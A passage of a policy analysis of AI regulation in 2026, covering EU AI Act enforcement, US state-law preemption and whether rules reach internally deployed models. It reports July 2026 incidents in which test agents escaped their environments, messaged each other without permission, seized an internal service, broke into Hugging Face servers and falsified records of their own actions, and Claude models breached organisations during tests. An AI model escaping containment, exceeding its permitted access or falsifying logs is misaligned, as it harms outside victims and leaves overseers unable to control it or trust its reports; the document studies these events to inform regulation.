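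Members of Congress have proposed two bills that would fill part of the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The bills would help a business whose servers an agent had entered, but they would not enable developers or operators to pay for a trillion-dollar loss. General law is therefore most useful for harms of ordinary size with a known victim and a known model. The case for rules that apply before any harm occurs is strongest for catastrophic harms, which the state laws also target.

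### Attempts to displace state law without a statute

The federal government has tried to remove state AI laws before replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

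On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would declare a law like Colorado's AI Act "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and it is implied when the two laws conflict but Congress has not mentioned state law.

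The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. Its argument about the order is hard to dispute, because an executive order instructs federal officials and does not override a state statute. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* advises companies to assume that the California and New York laws remain fully operative. EPIC's argument about the FTC is less clear-cut, because courts sometimes find implied preemption. But they need a federal law or regulation that the state law conflicts with, and a policy statement only gives an agency's opinion of what existing law means. The FTC's theory looks weakest against the frontier laws, since Congress has enacted no scheme for catastrophic risk that SB 53 could obstruct.

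Pressure can lead a state to change its law even without a court victory, though. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". New York completed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315 after the executive order, which suggests that threats of lawsuits and lost broadband money have not deterred states from regulating frontier developers in particular.

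The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for a single national rulebook. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of complying with a frontier law.

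CCIA's warning about fragmentation, which it made against a broad AI law in Connecticut, is a better argument. A company that sells hiring software in 50 states could face 50 definitions of discrimination. Frontier developers face much less fragmentation so far, because the three state laws share their thresholds and definitions, and a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor will satisfy the strictest version of each main duty. This could change if more states legislate without copying California. Congress could avoid EPIC's objection about legal authority by preempting the state laws by statute, as the FRONTIER Act now before it would do for some duties.

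## The case that the EU rules are untested

The EU can fine a frontier developer far more than any US state or South Korea can, but by early December 2026 it had used only its mildest power, requesting information. It had not announced an evaluation of a model, an order to a provider or a fine. People who call the AI Act untested can accept that its powers are strong on paper, but they argue that nobody can know how effective those powers are until the Commission uses them against a company that resists.

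Whether a fine deters a company depends on how likely it is as well as how large. The hypothetical provider with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If its managers expect a 1% chance of a €120 million fine, a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost of breaking the rules is €1.2 million, or about 16 minutes' turnover. If they expect a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €600 million, 500 times as much. The managers can't tell from the text of the law which guess is closer, and they have no past decisions to go by.

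The law's meaning is uncertain too. No court has yet said what counts as a "state of the art" evaluation, or when concern about a model is "serious and substantiated" enough for the Commission to order safeguards. It is also unclear how quickly a developer in San Francisco would give EU testers access to a model, and whether those testers would find anything the developer's own staff had missed. The power to withdraw a model is the hardest to judge, because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it, and a developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would accept this.

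### Four months of requests

The Commission knew about the summer's incidents before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

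The Commission took its first formal step in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* both reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

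The requests covered two subjects, the first of which was safety and security. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI could steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others.

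The second subject was copyright. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, they had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. Euractiv describes the group more broadly, as companies that had failed to do one or the other.

Both subjects concern real duties, but the safety questions are more relevant to whether the Act can control a dangerous model. While anyone can check a website for a training summary, only the developer and a regulator with access to its records can tell whether its test environments are secure.

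According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Accounts differ on whether a company must answer such a request. For AI systems, Mondaq says a company need not answer but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply, while a request made by formal decision carries heavier consequences. For model providers, Euractiv reports that the law requires an answer, but that a second request would come before any fine for not replying. Either way, the AI Office chose a gentle first step. The difference would matter if a company refused to reply, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

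At first the Commission named no recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In the same interview she suggested that some developers' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This leaves the first decision to the company, although the Act would also let the Commission restrict such a model.

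Also on 9 October, she told the Act's Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both American companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent its formal requests. This is the best public evidence so far that the Office will not simply accept what a developer chooses to send.

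In November, Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further, more specific questions. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so reasoning that is hard to follow could weaken safeguards the company has already described to regulators.

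Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission asked about the incidents in October, so its questions may be some weeks older than the November reports. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a less authoritative source, says the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would be the first against a frontier developer under the AI Act, though opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

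Such a case might still leave the main safety duties untested. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court agreed that the exemption applied, it would not need to decide whether the companies' precautions were adequate. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct in July, before it had the power to issue fines, although their duties had applied since August 2025.

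### Staff and outside experts

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. In June Virkkunen said that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Different dates and ways of counting could explain the small differences between these figures.

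The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, the two teams together would grow from 72 people to 110. That would still be 50 short of Pour Demain's target of at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030.

Only about 35 people work on enforcement at the EU's AI Office, according to Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk. That staff looks adequate for the number of companies, because only a few developers train models with systemic risk. Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on those developers.

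However, a single case can take a lot of work. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If the AI Office's 38 safety staff divided up the runs to check that count, each would have nearly 3,700 to read. In practice they would use software or take a sample, but they would still need complete records from Anthropic and the skill to interpret them.

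The Office also supervises systems such as ChatGPT and has to pursue more than 30 companies over copyright. Developers know that a few unusually large cases could occupy most of its specialists.

Outside experts make up for part of the shortage. The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

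In July 2025 the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts about dangerous models during the year before it could enforce the GPAI duties, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's members until ten of those twelve months had passed. The main substitute for enforcement was therefore missing for most of the year, though the delay does not show that enforcement will fail.

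The Office can also learn about violations from people who have seen them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three channels:

- a general complaints tool, which does not accept complaints about the duties of GPAI model providers;
- a channel for companies that build on another company's model, which requires a signed and reasoned complaint;
- a whistleblower tool for employees, contractors and others with inside knowledge, who can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

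The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable one for frontier risks. Companies that build on a model rarely see how its developer tests it, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. An engineer who knows that a team skipped an evaluation has better evidence and takes less risk by reporting it through an anonymous channel.

### Pressure to act and pressure to wait

Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by early February 2027, would probably set the tone for years, and that her group wanted its message on record before the first decisions.

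Touzet also warned against waiting for a major incident. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but did not want regulators to ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. A regulator that chooses its cases from the news could miss these risks. The July incidents left logs and victims, but a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen might not become public until somebody used it.

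Others thought the Commission was already too slow. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". That was a fair description of the public response, but Commission officials were in contact with OpenAI by the end of the month.

The Future Society's open letter to EU leaders repeated the demand for full enforcement in November, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. It also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

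Opposition comes mainly from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine was unrelated to AI safety, but both companies now facing proceedings under the AI Act are American, and Bloomberg expects the cases to increase tension with the US government.

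It is hard to tell whether the threats have changed anything. A delay until January could have many causes, such as the time lawyers need to study the companies' replies. The Commission's record also suggests that US objections do not always stop it. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2025, opened another investigation of the company the next month, and then announced the Google fine. The pressure may have more effect on the size of a fine, or on a decision to withdraw an American model, than on a request for documents. The Commission hasn't yet had to make either decision about a frontier model.

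According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, and the Commission, encouraged by the result, renewed its push for a global pact on AI. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

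A pact could help with incidents that cross borders. Wanting one could also make the Commission more cautious, because it would be asking Washington for cooperation while preparing cases against two of America's leading AI companies. The elections also left Trump, the source of the threats, in office until January 2029.

### How other EU laws began

Four months is a short time in EU enforcement, and the Commission's supporters can point to older laws that also began with dialogue and questions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applied from 25 May 2018. Four months later, no regulator had issued a large fine under it. France's regulator fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, almost eight months after the law began to apply. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies, did not fine one of them under the GDPR until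 December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks, is a closer comparison to the AI Act than the GDPR, which national authorities enforce, because the Commission enforces the DSA directly against the largest platforms. The first DSA fine went to X, so that case offers a rough timetable for enforcing the AI Act.

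| Step | DSA: the case against X | AI Act: frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 August 2023, when duties began for the largest platforms | 2 August 2026, when enforcement powers began |
| First request for information | 12 October 2023, after 48 days | 24 August 2026, after 22 days |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, after 115 days | None by 4 December, after 124 days; planned for December or January |
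| Preliminary findings | July 2024, after more than 10 months | None |
| Fine | €120 million on 5 December 2025, after more than 27 months | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests sooner than the Commission did under the DSA, and will likely open proceedings only slightly later. Given this timing, the lack of a fine is almost no evidence about the Commission's resolve. The comparison somewhat favors the AI Office, though, because it had already spent a year talking with frontier developers before its powers began.

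Critics are impatient because, at the pace of the X case, the first AI Act fine would arrive around November 2028, long after the models concerned had ceased to be frontier models. The fine could still affect how the company tested later models, but it would not address the original danger. For an urgent risk, the Commission would need its powers to evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model, and the slow pace of fines under other laws gives little indication of how fast it could use those powers.

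Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-backup company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says they did in the early days of the GDPR and of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine. His prediction is plausible, but the AI Office had not issued such an order to a model provider by early December either.

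In January 2026 the Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against X over Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security. This shows that the Commission can act against AI under a law that predates today's chatbots, without waiting for its AI Act powers. But the case concerns illegal content on a large platform, which regulators have long experience of judging. The Commission doesn't have to decide in this case whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A frontier model that a company sells only to businesses, or keeps for its own engineers, could pose those dangers without being part of a platform the DSA covers.

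Supporters can also argue that the AI Office may be effective even if little of its work is visible. If it persuaded a developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, the public might never hear of it. Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public, at a time when the Commission could not yet fine them, and Mätzler describes supervision during the grace period as very cooperative.

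The copyright requests suggest otherwise. A year after the duty to publish a training summary began, the Commission was still writing to more than 30 companies about it. Some of them may have had until August 2027 because their models were older, so the number is not a count of violations. Even so, many companies had not taken this simple step, which anyone could check, despite the Commission's informal approach. The safety duties cost more to meet, and outsiders can see much less of the result, so the lack of public complaints about them is weak evidence that developers comply.

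## Whether the laws reach models before release and loss of control

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing, but most of the duties described so far begin when a developer releases a model. Defenders of the AI Act argue that its duties cover a model's whole life. If they are wrong, the Act can do little about loss of control, because a developer may well first lose control of a model in its own laboratory.

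### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in closed environments and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do without them. Agents, which are models given tools and left to work on a task, got out of these environments. They communicated with each other without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

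| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
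| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

METR, which tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. The counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 long transcripts, and they warn that such tools are often unreliable. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day,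 adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The difference between the two models involved matters for every law discussed below. An internal research model did most of the damage. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. OpenAI sells the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, although the tested version had reduced safeguards. Its agents repeated one of the intrusions and copied some private data into a public dataset.

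OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past controls. A regulator might find the configuration error easier to treat as a lack of care, but the first legal problem in both cases is that the models were under test.

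### The same facts under different laws

The next table applies the EU and Californian rules to the Hugging Face facts. No court has ruled on any of these questions, so "settled" means only that the text leaves little room for dispute.

| Question | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Do the EU Act's duties apply? | Arguable; probably not, unless a closely related model reached the EU market | Settled: yes, from the day OpenAI placed it on the EU market |
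| Did OpenAI owe the AI Office an incident report? | Arguable, and only if the duties apply | Arguable under the Act; probably yes under the Code of Practice |
| Did OpenAI owe California an incident report? | Arguable; probably not | Arguable; probably not |
| Does California require OpenAI to manage risks from internal use? | Settled: yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations | Settled: yes, on the same condition |

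Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes any research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. OpenAI could rely on both for the internal model, since the break-in happened during a test and the company had no plans to sell the model. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, understands Article 2(8) to cover planning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and post-training, which together make up nearly everything a developer does before anyone puts the model to use.

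The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. OpenAI's test probably did not meet this definition, even once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI did not intend to try anything out there.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much easier case. Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run, and it remains the same model through development, sale and use. Switching off its safeguards for a test does not create a new model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI's duties also applied to the tests. If the Commission brings a case, it may therefore prefer to base it on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model played the smaller part.

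### Purely internal use

The internal model might still come under the Act if OpenAI was using it as well as testing it. Recital 97 says the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

OpenAI would have some difficulty meeting each condition. It could argue that no product depended on the internal model, but the Commission could reply that developers make their next products by doing research on prototypes. It would also be hard to argue that the model affected nobody's rights, because the agents used Hugging Face users' login credentials. OpenAI could respond that the recital is about the effects of normal use, and that an accident shouldn't change a model's legal status after the fact.

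The recital's next sentence supports the Commission more clearly. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potentially very harmful effects. Read literally, it means a frontier developer could never rely on the exemption for internal use. But the recital then repeats that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and a model outside that definition cannot belong to the systemic-risk class. In any case, courts can use a recital to help interpret the articles, but not to override them.

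### Scholarly readings of internal deployment

Academic work on the Act has focused on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026) argues in detail that the Act covers internal deployment, though it calls the question open.

Pistillo's argument starts with AI systems, where the text supports it most. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If an American developer builds a programming assistant on an unreleased model and gives it to engineers in its Dublin office, then on his reading it has put a system into service in the EU, even though no customer has seen it.

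The Act is harder to apply to models, because its article on scope mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service. Pistillo responds by citing another part of recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Employees can't do much with a model until it has an interface, tools and permissions, so nearly every useful internal model is part of some system. The model underlying the Dublin engineers' assistant would therefore fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but exempt those built on its most capable ones.

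The case against Pistillo's argument is mostly textual. The legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for models in the same sentence, and a court could well conclude that they left it out on purpose. Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any use of a model in the provider's own business places it on the market. He concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The Commission's guidelines support the broader argument by giving "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

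A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Frontier developers increasingly use their most capable internal models to help build the next ones. If that work counts as scientific research, the exemption could cover the use that most worries safety researchers. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower, because recital 25 of the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term.

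He looks for one in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. Applied to AI, this suggests considering the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research. Work to make better use of a company's chips would count as product development.

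OpenAI's internal model does badly on both questions. The company trained it to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, which are useful qualities in a product, and METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. However, the preamble to another EU law, the GDPR, treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo himself points out that scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. The comparison with chemicals is helpful, but a court would be free to ignore it.

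Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, agree that the Act's text suggests it covers internal models and that the exemption for science is narrow, but they are less confident that this would help in practice. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints and independent researchers' tests. Without such signals from internal models, a regulator can't find out for itself which models exist, what they can do or how a company uses them. It would have to open an investigation to get this information, but would need the information to open one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Christoph Winter, the general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the Act, believes that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

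Even Pistillo's reading would not clearly cover the model that did most of the damage in July, because he accepts that testing before internal deployment is outside the Act. The Act could apply if OpenAI's researchers had already been using the model as a working tool and some of them were in the EU, but probably not if a few people in California were only running experiments on it.

### The Code, the incident report and the border

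The safety chapter of the Code of Practice has stronger language on development than the Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI, have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must always examine. Whether OpenAI lost control in the Code's sense is a matter of degree. From 8 to 19 July it did not know what its agents were doing outside their test environments, but it was able to shut them down once it found out.

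The Code can't widen the Act's scope, though. Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers a model from what a provider must do before releasing a covered model. The Code addresses only the second question. Kwon and Casper note that signatories must write a detailed model report when they place a model on the market. But for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office has to rely mainly on the general safety framework.

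The Act and the Code also differ on incident reports. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in killed nobody and was not irreversible. Access to private datasets could have infringed the right to data protection if the datasets held personal information about people in the EU, and Hugging Face could claim serious harm to its property, but either argument might fail. The Code is clearer because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

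If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI had told the Commission before it went public on 21 July, so it met the deadline if its message contained the details that the Code requires. But OpenAI had learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its own services. If that was already a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began. OpenAI could reply that a problem inside its own network, with no outside victim, was not yet serious. A single day's notice would hardly have let the AI Office prevent the attack, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and decide whether it was safe to continue. The company's security leaders did not then know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had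 seen signs of it in May.

The Act's territorial scope is another difficulty, because its duties on models depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market, not on where the provider is based or where the harm occurs. An attack on a server in Frankfurt by a model that nobody had placed on the EU market would therefore not, by itself, bring the model under the Act. The Act also covers AI systems from outside the EU if people use their output inside it, and commands that run on a European server are arguably output. But a recital limits this coverage to output that the company intended for use in the EU, and OpenAI did not intend any such use.

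Even when the Act covers a model, the place of harm matters, because systemic risk is about effects on the EU. The Future Society and its partners claim in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that AI systems attacked European IT systems in this year's incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies where the EU had been affected, so it evidently did not consider the point settled.

### California, China and the Council of Europe

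California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not the model is on the market, so the argument about release does not apply. If the internal model took more than 10^26 operations to train, it was a frontier model from the start. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not given a compute figure for either.

The break-in was probably not reportable as a loss of control, however, because there is no sign that it hurt anyone. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, and METR's findings make it relevant. Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

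OpenAI could argue that the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test, not the people who ran it, although those people read the same records. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception is unlikely to help OpenAI, since the July test was about hacking. Its best argument is that the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a few false log entries don't obviously do. However, hundreds of agents were carrying out a cyberattack at the time without human supervision, which the act includes among the ways a catastrophe could happen. If the clause did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or until about 4 August.

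The duties on internal use are firmer. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. If OpenAI promised controls in its framework but didn't apply them in July, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that a catastrophe had occurred.

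Kwon and Casper find two weaknesses in these duties. Part of the framework concerns a company's decision to use a model "extensively" internally, but the act does not define that word, and a model with only a few users might not qualify. The state also receives summaries of test results, not the results themselves, and nobody independent checks them. New York's act, which takes effect in January, also uses the vague word "extensively."

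China's Interim Measures would not have applied to a similar test, because it involved no service for the public. The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force and would bind only governments, but it covers tests that could interfere with human rights, so it might have obliged a government to look into such a test.

### Duties that reach back from a later release

The best defence of rules that begin at release is that developers have to prepare for them earlier. A company that plans to sell a frontier model in the EU next year cannot do all the required testing and reporting in the last week before release. A developer that ignored dangerous behaviour during development would also have trouble writing an honest report at release.

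This is persuasive for a model that the developer releases. Freshfields' account of the guidelines also supports it, because if a model keeps its legal identity from the first large training run, events during training are part of that model's history. If a developer hid an escape during training and then sold the model, the Commission could treat the hidden escape as evidence that the risk assessment was inadequate.

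Even then, the AI Office may learn of the danger late. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release in 2023, and a METR study from May 2026, cited by Pistillo, found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. A model can also change a lot during that time. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal model, it found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. An assessment from the start of the run would have missed most of this. The Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but Kwon and Casper observe that the company decides which changes are material.

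The defence is weakest for a model that is never released, because the duties apply to earlier development only if a release follows. Suppose a developer plans to release a model, sees it break out of a test, and cancels the release. Cancelling is the responsible choice, but it may also end the company's duties under the AI Act, including any duty to explain the incident. The more alarming the test, the more likely this outcome becomes. The public is usually safer without the release, but less clearly so if the company keeps using the model to write code or train other models.

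Developers have strong reasons to use their models internally. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a model could be worth more to the company doing research in-house than sold as a product. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is "upstream" of everything the public sees, because a company's current internal models help determine which models it can release later. If a flawed internal model helped to train a public one, the provider would have to assess the public model, but the AI Office might know very little about where the flaw came from.

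The Commission has one way to reach some unreleased models, which is to treat them as the same model as a released one. On 19 July, agents based on a second internal model regained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this model came from the same family as Astra, its next product at the time, but was a distinct model with different post-training. If "family" means that both came from a single pre-training run, the guidelines suggest that they are legally one model, even though OpenAI calls them distinct. Placing Astra on the EU market would then make the duties apply to the unreleased model too. The same could be true of the model behind the Hugging Face attack if it shared its pre-training with GPT-5.6 Sol or another product. This argument is untested, and a developer could defeat it by pre-training its research models separately, though that would be very expensive.

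### What would settle the question

The Commission could act fastest by revising its guidelines, which already treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. It could add a few paragraphs explaining when testing becomes use, whether research on AI counts as scientific research, and when two models from one training run count as the same model. Companies would take the changes seriously, but one that disagreed could still contest the Commission's reading in court.

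A decision in the current inquiries would carry more weight, provided it dealt with the internal model. The Commission could instead fine OpenAI for failing to assess the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, without addressing the harder question of the internal model. It could also accept a binding promise of better safeguards and close the case, which might be the best short-term result for safety but the least informative about the law.

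Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, and it would need a suitable case. A company that the Commission had fined could bring one, but the first fine may be years away. If the Court sided with the company, developers would know for certain that they could keep a frontier model outside the Act by using it only internally.

An amendment could resolve the matter however the courts read the present text. Legislators could add "putting into service" to the wording on general-purpose models, which would cover the Dublin engineers' assistant but not a model under test. To cover the July events with certainty, they would also have to narrow the exclusion for testing. This is hard to draft, and the AI Kill Switch Act now before the US Congress also has a gap for tests. Researchers run many experiments, and applying every release duty to each one would mostly produce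 paperwork. A narrower amendment could require developers to report any escape from a test environment by a model above the compute threshold, whether or not they meant to sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their incidents to the Commission without such a rule, so it would add little work for developers that already do this.

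## Whether compute thresholds and developers' own reports can identify dangerous models

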